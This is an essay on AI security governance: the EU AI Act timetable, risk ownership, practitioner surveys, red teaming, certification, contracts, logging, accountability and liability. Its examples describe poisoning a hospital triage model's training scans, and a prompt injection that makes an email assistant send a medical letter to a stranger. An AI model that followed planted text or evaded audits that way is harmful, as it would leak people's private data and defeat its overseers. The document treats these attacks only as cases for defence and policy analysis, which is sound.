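The usual reply is that much of the law already applies. National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause. The AI Act's original prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. Medical device law already requires manufacturers to address the security of their software, so some law already covers the triage systems that hospitals buy.

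That reply is weaker for other uses, such as a web service that ranks job applicants, which may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Data protection law requires the operator to secure the applicants' data, but it was not written to make the operator test whether someone can manipulate the ranking. For such a service, the delay removes a specific duty that no other law fully replaces.

A better defence of the delay is that the duty would have done little in August 2026, without a security standard or enough authorities to enforce it. Providers would have written justifications that few people were ready to assess. This defence holds only if the standards are ready in time. The new dates are fixed, so if prEN 18282 is delayed by another year, providers will face the same problem in December 2027.

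More time may not be enough to close the governance gap for AI agents. Zhang and colleagues argue that the gap is "structural as well as temporal", because several promising defences depend on coordination between institutions that does not yet exist. Safeguards for the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools, are one example. An employer cannot verify a tool from an unknown maker on its own, and the AI Act's timetable does not include creating a body to do so. The Act also adds no new duty on 2 December 2027 to secure an assistant that only handles ordinary mail.

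## How organisations decide, and who owns the risk

The law places most of its duties on whole organisations, and the people inside them have to divide up the work. When a hospital buys a triage system, the system's security depends on who makes five decisions. One sensible arrangement would be:

| Task | Who does it | What that person needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Write the threat model | The hospital's security officer | The supplier's account of how it trained the model, and the radiologists' view of how long patients can wait |
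| Approve or block release | A safety lead outside the project | All the test results, including the failures |
| Accept the residual risk | The medical director | A plain statement of what could still go wrong |
| Watch the system in use | One named person in the radiology department | Reports from the supplier, security staff and radiologists |
| Switch it off | The radiologist on duty | A fallback that staff have practised |

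A hospital's security officer knows its network but probably not the model, which is why the NCSC advises designers to combine expertise in machine learning with knowledge of the wider system. The person who can block a release should have nothing to gain from an early launch. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, recommends "three lines of defence" for this kind of problem in *2026 how to manage cyber and AI risk*. The people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate risk team sets rules for them and checks their work, and internal auditors check both groups.

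A hospital's security officer can estimate the residual risk, but the medical director should decide whether to accept it. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance each year that tampering will delay emergency scans overnight. The medical director can hire another radiologist or stop using the system, while the security officer can do neither. The acceptance records who made the decision, though patients still bear the harm. It should have an expiry date, and should lapse earlier if something important changes, such as the source of the training scans.

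After release, the supplier may notice a shift in the model's scores, security staff may notice a strange login, and a radiologist may notice an odd ranking. Each might dismiss what they saw as a minor fault, so one person should receive all three reports. If the rankings stop making sense during the night, the radiologist on duty should be able to go back to reading scans in order of arrival without waking the medical director.

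### Why the work falls between teams

Often nobody has been assigned responsibility for a model's security. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about what stopped them from defending their models. Only one had tested a model for attacks before release, and none monitored for attacks afterwards. When asked who was responsible, several named somebody else, such as the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company.

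An attack can cross the boundaries between teams. An attacker may poison data while one team is collecting it, a second team may have the best chance of detecting the poisoning during training, and the damage appears only when a third team runs the model. Data scientists in one study often did not know how their colleagues had gathered the data. Several assumed that data from inside the company was safe, without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

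People also misjudged what other teams could do. One manager in banking expected the security team to stop attackers before they reached the models. But clients could query those models, so a dishonest client could attack them without breaking in. Mink and colleagues recruited their participants through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, who may have weaker ties to a company's security staff than permanent employees.

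Knowledge also gets lost when one team hands a model to another. In *Green Lighting ML*, Gupta and Galinkin (2020) point out that the engineers who deploy a model often don't know its weaknesses and concentrate on keeping it running. Its developers could document these weaknesses, but this is slow and nobody enforces it. Gupta and Galinkin propose building automatic checks into the release process, so that engineers see a green light or a warning instead of a long document. These checks can cover only the attacks that someone has thought to include.

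When a hospital buys its model, lawyers are also involved in the handover. They can make the supplier promise "appropriate security" without knowing that the model retrains on scans nobody has checked. The security officer would know to ask about this, but may not see the contract until both sides have signed it.

A responsibility assignment matrix can expose such gaps before release. It is a table showing how involved each person is at each stage of a system's life. If a stage has no entries in the finished matrix, nobody is doing that part of the work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a template but leaves the cells blank, because the right entries differ between systems.

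### What practitioners said from 2020 to 2022

The best-known early study, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), covered 28 organisations, including 10 in cybersecurity and 5 in healthcare. At each one, the researchers interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. All 28 considered AI security important to their business, but only 6 were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools (the paper's introduction gives this as 25 out of 28). Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning software from large companies had already been hardened against attack.

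Boenisch, Battis and colleagues surveyed 83 practitioners online in the second half of 2020 for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021). Although 65% called the security of models important or very important, 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks in the questionnaire. People who rated security as important knew no more about it than the others. Knowledge did not depend on company size either, and some companies of every size had nobody responsible for securing models. The participants were unpaid volunteers who knew what the survey was about, so the wider profession may have known even less.

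In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. About 17% said someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five people (3.6%) described something the researchers could classify as an attack on machine learning. Two of those five cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that this was deliberate. In another case, a partner company's employees stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data for a system they feared would replace them, a threat that a model considering only outsiders would have missed.

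Respondents to the same survey reported how many of seven types of protection, such as an incident response plan, their organisation had. Organisations had more if they had already experienced a circumvention, expected an attack or had used machine learning for longer. Size made no significant difference. The link with past circumventions suggests that many organisations start to defend themselves only after something goes wrong. Alternatively, better-protected organisations may notice more attacks, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

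*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that low concern about the security of machine learning systems may have reflected how little access outsiders had to most models in use. If so, the low concern was not necessarily a mistake. Outsiders may still have little access to a hospital's triage system, but that is not true of an email assistant.

### What has changed since

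The UK government now asks businesses about AI in its main cybersecurity survey. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) gathered responses between August and December 2025. Intertek's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025 2026* reports that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only 24% of that group, or about 7% of all businesses, had practices for managing AI's security risks. The proportion with such practices may be higher among businesses that already use AI, since those still considering it have less to protect.

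In the 2020 interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues, 3 of 25 organisations (12%) said that they secured their ML systems. The government survey's figure is about twice as high, but the two aren't directly comparable. The interviews mostly covered large organisations with mature machine learning, while the government surveys businesses of all sizes and asks a different question.

According to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*, the share of businesses with a board member responsible for cybersecurity rose from 27% to 31%, after falling for five years. But only 25% had a formal incident response plan, so many businesses have not decided in advance who may switch off a system.

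Security staff also use language models themselves. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 staff at security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. Many doubted the models' reliability but were keen to adopt them, citing competitive pressure. Interviewees recommended safeguards, such as running the models on their own premises, but had rarely put them in place. Their main worry had shifted from false alarms to real attacks that a model might miss while people relied on it.

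Some recent publications are less current than their dates suggest. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says that security still depends largely on what individual practitioners know, but it relies partly on Boenisch and colleagues' survey from 2020. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that professionals with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. They surveyed only 12 people, some recruited at a conference in 2023.

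### Registers and inventories

A risk register is a list of the risks an organisation knows about, with an owner and a plan for each. A poor entry for the triage system might read "AI could be attacked; medium; IT department". A better entry would record that someone with access to the image archive could add altered scans to the training data, and that emergency patients might then wait until morning. It would also record that the medical director accepts this risk until June, and that a radiologist looks at every emergency scan within an hour.

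The better entry shows that somebody has thought about the risk and can be asked about it later. It doesn't show that the estimate is right, and the register can't include a risk nobody has noticed. Small accepted risks add up across departments, just as small risks do across suppliers, so someone has to look at the total as well as the individual entries.

An inventory lists the models an organisation uses and the data, software and tools they depend on. When researchers find a flaw in a particular language model, a hospital can look up which of its systems contain that model instead of phoning every department. The inventory is only useful if it is current. It will miss an AI assistant that an employee signed up for without telling anyone, and it will be wrong if a supplier replaces a model without notice.

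### An agent as a privileged user

The inventory should also list AI agents as users. Organisations usually keep close control of privileged accounts, which can do more than an ordinary employee's account, such as an administrator's. *Thought for the week*, an October 2026 opinion piece by the lawyer Hengesbaugh, endorses treating agents the same way. It quotes five questions from a Forbes article: which agents are running and who owns them, what they can reach, what they can do without approval, whether anyone monitors them, and whether their access can be cut off at once.

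An agent also needs its own identity. If the email assistant logs in as the employee it works for and sends the customer's medical letter to a stranger, the records will list the employee as the sender. If the assistant has a separate identity, an investigator can tell which messages it sent, and the employer can block it without locking the employee out.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, recommend replacing standing access with access that lasts only for the length of a task. An assistant that does 2,000 five-minute tasks a year would have access for about 167 hours, or 2% of the year, so stolen credentials would usually give a thief no access. But a prompt injection arrives while the assistant is working and has access, so the employer also has to limit what the assistant can do during each task.

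Kurtz and Krawiecka are especially worried about agents that pass work to other agents. If an assistant asks a booking agent to arrange a trip, and that agent calls on a payment agent, the company may have no record of who authorised the payment. They propose recording every handover in a form that others can verify. Nobody has yet tested this proposal in a company, but official bodies are working on the same problem. In 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre began a project on the identity and authorisation of agents. ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026) reports that several national bodies and regulators jointly issued guidance on agents and cybersecurity in May.

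Hengesbaugh doubts that people can react quickly enough to interrupt an attack through an agent, and wants software to revoke the agent's access automatically. The argument is convincing for an attack already under way, although a false alarm would also stop legitimate work. It is a weaker argument against requiring approval before an action, because a message that needs a person's consent is not sent until that person approves it, however fast the attacker is.

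A log of everything an email assistant reads includes what employees and customers wrote, and those people have privacy rights. Hengesbaugh's claim that companies can generally monitor agents freely, because agents have no privacy rights, is therefore too simple for email assistants.

### Internal red teams

An internal red team is a group of employees who attack their organisation's systems to find weaknesses, while a blue team defends those systems. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because the team may have lacked the time, skill or permission to try harder.

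For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the product, and four said testing sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem was expensive and delayed the launch. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win.

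Another tester's red team broke into weather prediction software and found that they could pause the sensors. The weakness was in the system's basic design, and the defenders had no way to fix it. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. The exercise had worked as intended, but at a point when nobody wanted the result.

Other teams had too narrow a task. One outside expert tested a government chatbot by trying to make it produce any term from a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive ones. The results are easy to count and report, but a system can pass this test and still give dangerous advice without using any of the listed terms.

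Most of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed dealt with harmful text and images, more than half had less than a year's experience, and many were recruited through personal contacts. The study therefore can't show how common these pressures are, especially outside China. But the same incentive exists wherever a red team reports to the manager whose launch it might delay. The hospital could ask its supplier to have the red team report directly to someone outside the product group and begin testing while the design can still change.

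### Does certification improve security?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. To be certified, an organisation must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor checks that it does so, but only in the part of the organisation that the certificate covers. If the certificate covers a software company's development office, for example, the auditor does not check how a hospital has connected the company's product to its network.

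The main objection is that an auditor can confirm that a process exists without finding out whether an attack would work. Breier and colleagues cite a checklist with separate items for whether a control is present, whether it works without errors, whether it achieves its purpose, and whether people follow the procedures. For example, a rule might allow the triage model to learn only from scans made by registered scanners. An auditor can read the rule and sample the records to see whether staff obey it, but someone has to try disguising a scan's origin to find out whether an intruder could.

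One of the 15 participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that current ISO standards are not sufficient for evaluating AI systems because they don't assess anything in a mathematically proven way. Requiring mathematical proof is too strict, since few defences come with one. But a buyer could reasonably ask for the results of an actual attack as well as a certificate.

The argument for a formal process is that without one, nobody looks for weaknesses or has the job of fixing them. Experience with conventional software offers some support for this. After the Code Red worm exploited a single faulty line in its server software in 2001, Microsoft stopped writing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to find and fix flaws. It then made this work routine, calling it the Security Development Lifecycle. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft,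 report that 45% fewer vulnerabilities were found in Windows Vista than in Windows XP, and 91% fewer in SQL Server 2005 than in SQL Server 2000.

Those comparisons can't isolate the effect of the process, because the products also changed in other ways and the number of reported flaws depends on how hard people look. The engineers also searched for flaws and repaired them without any certificate being involved, so the comparisons are better evidence for good processes than for certification.

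Boenisch and colleagues asked 64 practitioners in the EU about data protection law. Most said that the GDPR had not changed their machine learning work at all, and even those who handled personal data reported no great changes. One described the change as having "checked some boxes" in a cloud service. Unlike the GDPR, which is law, ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but as a general management standard it could also change an organisation's paperwork without affecting the people who train its models.

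Comparing certified and uncertified firms would not show whether certification reduces breaches, because careful firms may be more likely to get certified. In a hypothetical group of 100 careful firms, 4% suffer a breach each year, while in a group of 100 careless firms, 12% do. If 80 of the careful firms and 20 of the careless ones get certified, and certification has no effect, 5.6% of certified firms will suffer a breach, against 10.4% of the others. Certification would then appear to cut breaches almost in half. A fairer test would follow similar firms before and after certification, but there is little evidence of that kind for ISO/IEC 42001 because the standard is so new.

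Certification is therefore reasonable evidence that a supplier has somebody in charge of AI risk, but not a reliable guide to how well a particular product resists attack. The hospital should ask what the certificate covers, which attacks the supplier has tried on the triage system, and what it changed as a result.

### Supplier contracts

A contract can give the hospital information and powers it would otherwise lack. It might require the supplier to announce model updates in advance, share test results, report incidents within a day and keep the previous version available. These promises help the hospital's staff do their jobs, and most of them cost the supplier little.

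A vendor's promises about security are less useful if the customer can't check them. Participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* said that they couldn't assure their own clients that their AI systems were secure, because they had no assurance about their vendors. Slaughter and May's *Government publishes the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey* reports that only 14% of UK businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 7% looked further down the supply chain.

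Contracts also limit what the supplier will pay if something goes wrong, often to a multiple of the customer's fees. Suppose the hospital pays €100,000 a year, the contract caps the supplier's liability at that amount, and a successful attack would cost the hospital €2 million. The supplier could reduce the yearly chance of such an attack from 2% to 1% by spending €5,000 a year per customer. This would lower the expected loss by €20,000 a year, but the supplier would save only €1,000 of that, so it would lose €4,000 a year on each customer.

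The hospital would save the other €19,000, so it should be willing to pay €5,000 more for the safer product. But if it can't tell which product is safer, it has no reason to pay extra, and a supplier that skipped the security work can offer a lower price. An independent test that buyers trust could therefore improve security more than a strict contract clause.

Suppliers have a fair argument for some limit on their liability. If one flaw costs each of 500 hospitals €2 million, the losses total €1 billion, and a supplier that earns €50 million a year in fees could never pay that. Its promise to cover all losses would therefore give the hospitals little protection. A hospital can negotiate, but a small clinic usually has to accept standard terms of service that leave most of the risk with the customer. Those terms are hard to reconcile with the NCSC's call for providers to take ownership of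 security outcomes for their customers.

Some customers rely on their providers for security. One organisation told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it rented its machine learning and expected the provider to make it robust. A practitioner in Boenisch and colleagues' survey relied on cloud companies to store data and train models, and hoped that their default security was enough. A customer may assume that its provider has taken responsibility for security when the provider has disclaimed it. Both can then be satisfied with a contract under which nobody does the work.

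### Deadlines and quiet years

Managers tend to get credit for a launch immediately, while an attack may come years later, when someone else is in charge. A participant in Mink and colleagues' study said that project schedules were so short that they left no time or energy for security. Others mentioned the cost of hiring specialists. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the firm aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would probably go after the worst and being the safest would make the product less pleasant to use.

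A rule that applies to every competitor weakens this pressure, since nobody gains an advantage by skipping the work. An organisation can do the same internally by making a security test a condition of release from the start, so that the schedule includes time for it.

Even a manager with plenty of time may find it hard to defend the security budget, because a successful defence usually has no visible result. Suppose a defence reduces successful attacks on a hospital from an average of one every 5 years to one every 10. The chance of a year without a successful attack rises from about 82% to 90%. The defence prevents half of the attacks, but most years would have passed without one anyway. After three years without an attack, a finance director may reasonably question whether the defence is worth funding.

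Because real attacks are rare, the hospital can measure how well its defences work in tests. Staff could add a few altered scans to a test copy of the system each month and record how many the checks catch, or time how long the night shift takes to switch to reading scans in order of arrival. If the checks caught nine out of ten altered scans last spring and catch only four now, the medical director has a reason to reconsider the risk before any patient is harmed.

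## Who answers when a defence fails

A customer whose medical letter went to a stranger will probably ask the employer what happened. The employer may reply only that it is sorry and takes security seriously. Accountability determines whether anyone can insist on a better answer.

### What accountability means

Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union's institutions, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a single person, such as a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. Someone other than the forum may impose them, as when a parliament acts on mismanagement that an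 ombudsman has exposed. Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

In the case of the letter, the employer is an actor and the data protection authority is a forum. The authority can demand documents, decide that the employer broke the law, and fine it. The customer can ask the same questions but will often need the authority or a court to get answers.

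Responsibility is a wider idea than accountability. An employee who approves a message without reading it is partly responsible for what follows, even if nobody asks about it. Liability is a duty to compensate. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes accountable parties, who step forward to answer, from liable parties, who pay. If the employer's insurer pays the customer €5,000 on condition that nobody admits anything, the payment settles the liability without giving her an explanation. Transparency means making information available. A software company that publishes a long report on its assistant's security is transparent, but publishing the report does not oblige the company to answer questions about her letter.

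People also call an organisation "accountable" as a compliment, meaning that it behaves openly and fairly. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* calls this accountability as a virtue and contrasts it with accountability as a mechanism. A company may sincerely believe it has the virtue even though no outside body has the power to question it.

The approval step in the email assistant is a form of control because it steers conduct in advance. Accountability looks back at what someone did, but it can also affect conduct in advance, since people who expect to answer for a decision often decide differently.

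### Four barriers in one supply chain

In 1996 Nissenbaum, who later developed contextual integrity, described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm caused by computer systems. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, updated them for machine learning. All four could arise in the misdirected letter case.

One barrier is the problem of many hands. Several parties contributed to the leak, and each has a plausible defence.

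| Party | Contribution | Possible defence | Evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained a model that sometimes follows planted text | Its documentation warned customers about this | Training records and test results |
| Software company | Connected the model to mail and tools | The employer chose the permissions | The assistant's instructions, and perhaps its logs |
| Employer | Let the assistant send mail outside the company | It bought a reputable product and required approval | Mail records and settings |
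| Employee | Approved the message | The screen showed only the first two lines | A memory of the screen |

All these defences could be true. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands inside an organisation: it can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Regulators usually choose the organisation, which saves them from working out which official did what. But the letter passed through three companies, so the authority would still have to work out which of them to question.

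The employer may also have to answer to many people. If a weakness exposed 10,000 customers' letters but only one leaked, the employer might have to answer only to the customer whose letter leaked, or to all 10,000. Cooper and colleagues point out that this is hard to settle when nobody knows which part of the system created the risk.

Another barrier is the habit of treating errors as "bugs" that nobody can prevent. Machine learning makes this excuse more believable, because a statistical model will always make some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94% accurate, as its engineers promised. The engineers could excuse any missed tumour by saying the system was performing as expected. Similarly, if the software company had measured that 1 hostile message in 1,000 succeeds, it could excuse the leaked letter as an expected failure.

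The excuse that the error was unavoidable fails because people chose to release a system with that error rate, and other people chose to connect it to medical letters. They can explain those choices even if nobody can explain the individual error. Views about which errors are unavoidable also change. Computer scientists could have accepted discriminatory outputs as a natural result of biased data, but many came to expect developers to correct them.

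A third barrier is blaming the computer. Air Canada tried this after refusing to honour a discount its chatbot had promised a passenger. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and lost (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Companies can also blame the user, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. The employee who clicked "approve" is easy to blame, especially if she had correctly approved 80 similar messages that day.

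The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim strong rights over their products while disclaiming responsibility for the results. The software company might refuse to show the customer's lawyer the assistant's instructions because they are a trade secret. Its terms of service might cap what it owes the employer. The customer never agreed to those terms, but she also has no contract with the software company, so she needs another legal basis for a claim.

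### A gap in both directions

A defence can work well even when nobody is accountable for its failures. Suppose a filter stops 999 hostile messages out of 1,000, but the company has never decided who would explain the one that gets through. Nobody notices that this responsibility is unassigned while the filter works, and after a leak each department refers the customer to another.

A person can also be answerable without having evidence of what happened. Suppose the employer has appointed a director to answer for all its AI systems, and the director is ready to explain the incident to the data protection authority. The mail records show only that the employee's account sent a message at 10:42. The software company has since replaced the model and deleted the assistant's working records. The director can apologise or resign, but can't tell the authority whether the cause was an attack, a mistake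 by the model or the employee's own decision. The authority might then punish the wrong party, and the same thing could happen again.

Jenkins and colleagues write that to oversee an agent effectively, a person needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. The director has the authority but not the information, which may belong to another company.

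### Logs, attribution and audits

Chandrasekaran and colleagues use "attribution" to mean finding out which party was responsible for a failure. Attribution depends on records that somebody decided to keep before the failure. In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues observed that engineers were not building ML systems with forensics in mind, and called on researchers to change this. They wanted systems to raise an alert when under attack and keep appropriate logs, and organisations to have plans for responding and recovering.

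For the email assistant, a useful log would record:

- the exact text that the model received, including any documents it retrieved
- the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools
- the permissions in force at the time
- each action that the assistant proposed or carried out
- what the approval screen displayed, and who approved it.

With these records, an investigator can replay the event. Suppose the customer claims that the leak happened because the software company left out a standard safeguard. The investigator runs the same situation 1,000 times without the safeguard, and the assistant sends the letter 400 times. With the safeguard, it sends the letter 100 times. If adding the safeguard never causes a leak, then the chance that it would have prevented this one is

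(400 − 100) / 400 = 75%

and a court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities could find for the customer. If the figures were 150 and 100, the chance would be only 33%. She would probably lose, even though leaving out the safeguard had raised the risk by half. The investigator can't do any of this if the developer has retired the model and kept no copy.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain that logging is harder for machine learning than for ordinary software because a model's behaviour depends on its data and on randomness as well as its code, so there is much more to record. Training, testing and use also need different records. If an intruder alters a hospital's training scans in March, the model may produce a wrong ranking in September, and a log that starts when the model goes into use would not include the cause.

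Even a complete log may not reveal an attack. In 2021, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no method for detecting membership inference while it was happening, because the attacker's queries can look just like ordinary ones. Investigators who find a hostile email in the log still have to work out who wrote it.

Anyone with something to hide may try to change the log. A common protection is to chain the entries together with a hash function H, which turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to obtain from a different text. Each entry's code also depends on the one before:

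hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If somebody alters entry 50, every code from the 50th onwards changes. The employer can send the latest code to an outside party every hour, so that any later change to the earlier entries shows up as a mismatch. The chain does not show that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

Someone also has to examine the records. Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguish internal audits, in which the model's owner has full access to the code and logs, from external ones, in which an outsider may only be able to send queries. The outsider has less evidence to work with, but the owner has a reason to report favourable results. Researchers have shown, for example, that a company could hide a model's unfairness from auditors by presenting a simpler model in its place. An independent auditor with an insider's access would avoid both problems, provided that a contract or law requires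 the company to grant that access.

### Traceability against privacy

A log detailed enough to show how the letter leaked will also contain the letter. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the records needed for accountability can become a form of surveillance. Their example is a medical agent that must be auditable because its mistakes could be catastrophic. Its audit trail may hold intimate details about patients.

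Deleting the log quickly reduces this risk but may destroy the evidence. Suppose the assistant reads 50,000 messages a year and the employer keeps their text for 30 days. A thief who copies the log gets about 4,100 messages instead of the 50,000 in a full year's log. But if the customer discovers the leak after 45 days, the text that caused it will have been deleted. The employer should therefore base the retention period on how long it usually takes to discover leaks, which it may not know.

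An organisation that runs an assistant can keep different records for different lengths of time. It might keep the full text of messages for 90 days, and the list of actions and a hash of each message for two years. If a copy of a message turns up later, the hash can confirm that it is the one the assistant read. An ordinary hash does not hide predictable messages, because someone who suspects that a test result was either "positive" or "negative" can hash both words and see which one matches. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this.

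Jenkins and colleagues also recommend restricting who can see incident records and disclosing only the relevant parts. Security staff might see which tools ran and when, but need a second person's agreement to open the text. The customer might see the entries about her own letter. Jenkins and colleagues would judge such a design by whether developers, deployers, regulators, courts and the people affected can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. Engineers can build the restrictions, but who is entitled to ask what depends on norms and law.

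### When outsiders bear the loss

An organisation has less reason to pay for defences, or for logs, if other people suffer most of the harm. In the earlier example, an employer could spend about €2,200 a year on having staff confirm outgoing messages and reduce its expected loss by €90,000, assuming it bore the whole €500,000 from each successful attack. If it bore only €10,000, and customers and other outsiders bore the rest, the same defence would reduce its expected loss by only €1,800, which is less than the defence costs.

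| | Everyone's losses | The employer's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Each successful attack | €500,000 | €10,000 |
| Expected yearly loss without confirmation | €100,000 | €2,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with confirmation | €10,000 | €200 |
| Yearly saving from confirmation | €90,000 | €1,800 |

Confirmation now saves the employer €1,800 but costs it €2,200, so the employer declines it. Nobody has miscalculated, but together the parties are almost €88,000 a year worse off.

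If the employer had to compensate outsiders in full, its saving would return to €90,000 and it would introduce confirmation. Much weaker liability would also be enough, because the decision changes once the employer bears a little over €12,000 of each loss, about 2.5% of the total, up from 2%. Confirmation would just cover its cost even if outsiders won full compensation after only 1 successful attack in 200.

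Even if victims usually can't prove what caused their loss, occasional success in court is enough to make a company adopt a cheap defence, though it may not be enough for an expensive one. If the only way to get the same protection were a redesign costing €60,000 a year, it would still be worthwhile because it would save €90,000 overall. But if outsiders could prove their case after only a third of the successful attacks, the redesign would save the employer only about €31,000, so the employer would not adopt it.

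Liability also has little effect on a company that can't pay. A start-up might have €1 million in assets and a product with a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing €200 million in losses. The expected loss is €2 million a year, but the start-up can lose only what it has, so its owners' expected loss is only €10,000 a year. They would reject a €50,000 repair that removed the danger.

Liability can also make organisations too cautious. Suppose a triage system saves ten patients a year by getting them treated in time, but causes one death because someone tampers with it. If the hospital has to pay for the death and receives nothing for the lives saved, its lawyers may advise switching the system off. This is less of a worry for an email assistant, because the employer that would pay for any leaks also gets most of the benefit.

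### Negligence when no defence is complete

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Since no known defence stops every prompt injection, a successful attack does not prove carelessness. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947, a precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. On the figures above, an employer that refused to spend €2,200 to prevent €90,000 of expected losses was negligent, because the test counts everybody's losses. An employer that required confirmation and suffered a leak anyway was probably not negligent, and the customer would have to bear her own loss.

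Courts also look at what careful companies normally do. In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed out that there was no established practice for defending against adversarial examples, so a court had nothing to compare a defendant with. They imagined a drone that injures someone after its image recognition fails. The manufacturer had taken a model from academic researchers, converted it to different software and run it on a commercial cloud service, and it was unclear how a court would divide the blame. ETSI's voluntary standard now partly makes up for the lack of established practice, at least for basic measures like narrow permissions.

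European data protection law already places some of the burden of proof on the organisation that held the data. In December 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation has to prove its security measures were appropriate, although a leak does not by itself show that they were inadequate. People's fear that criminals will misuse their leaked data can also count as harm. An employer with no records of what its AI assistant did would find it hard to prove that its measures were appropriate.

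Strict liability makes a party pay for certain harms even if it took every reasonable care. Cooper and colleagues favour it for harms to which many people contributed, because it moves the "bad luck" from the victims to those best placed to prevent it. Strict liability also affects whether a company uses a system at all. Suppose an assistant that requires confirmation is worth €9,000 a year to an employer but causes €10,000 a year in expected losses, of which €9,800 falls on outsiders. Under negligence rules, the employer has taken reasonable care and owes the outsiders nothing. It bears only €200 of the losses, so it gains €8,800 a year and keeps using the assistant. Under strict liability, it would bear all the losses and be €1,000 a year worse off, so it would stop using the assistant.

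Schneier thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company answers for its software as it would for its staff. He accepts that this liability could end many current uses of agents, but without it companies would have a reason to replace people with AI just to avoid liability. In June 2026 a German court similarly treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own statements, rejecting the defence that users can check the answers for themselves.

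This rule is sensible for the customer with the leaked letter because it gives her one party to pursue. The employer can then try to recover the money from the software company. But a small employer may have signed a contract that prevents this, and would then have to pay for a weakness that only its supplier could have fixed.

### Product liability in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim against a manufacturer without proving fault, but they must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. As Jenkins and colleagues note, the directive makes clear that software, including AI, can count as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

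A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take account of cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a hacker exploited the defect. It also remains liable for defects caused by its own updates, or by its failure to supply security updates it could have provided.

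The directive also deals with missing evidence. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. These rules give manufacturers mixed incentives to keep logs, because a good log might help them rebut the presumption but might also contain the evidence the claimant needs.

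The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, but not a loss of privacy alone. A patient whose condition worsened because someone had tampered with a triage system could therefore claim under it, but the customer with the leaked letter would probably have to rely on data protection law. The employer can't use the directive either, because only individuals can claim.

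Courts will still have to decide whether a general vulnerability to planted text counts as a defect. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although individual countries can remove it. This defence would hardly help manufacturers in cases of prompt injection, which is widely known.

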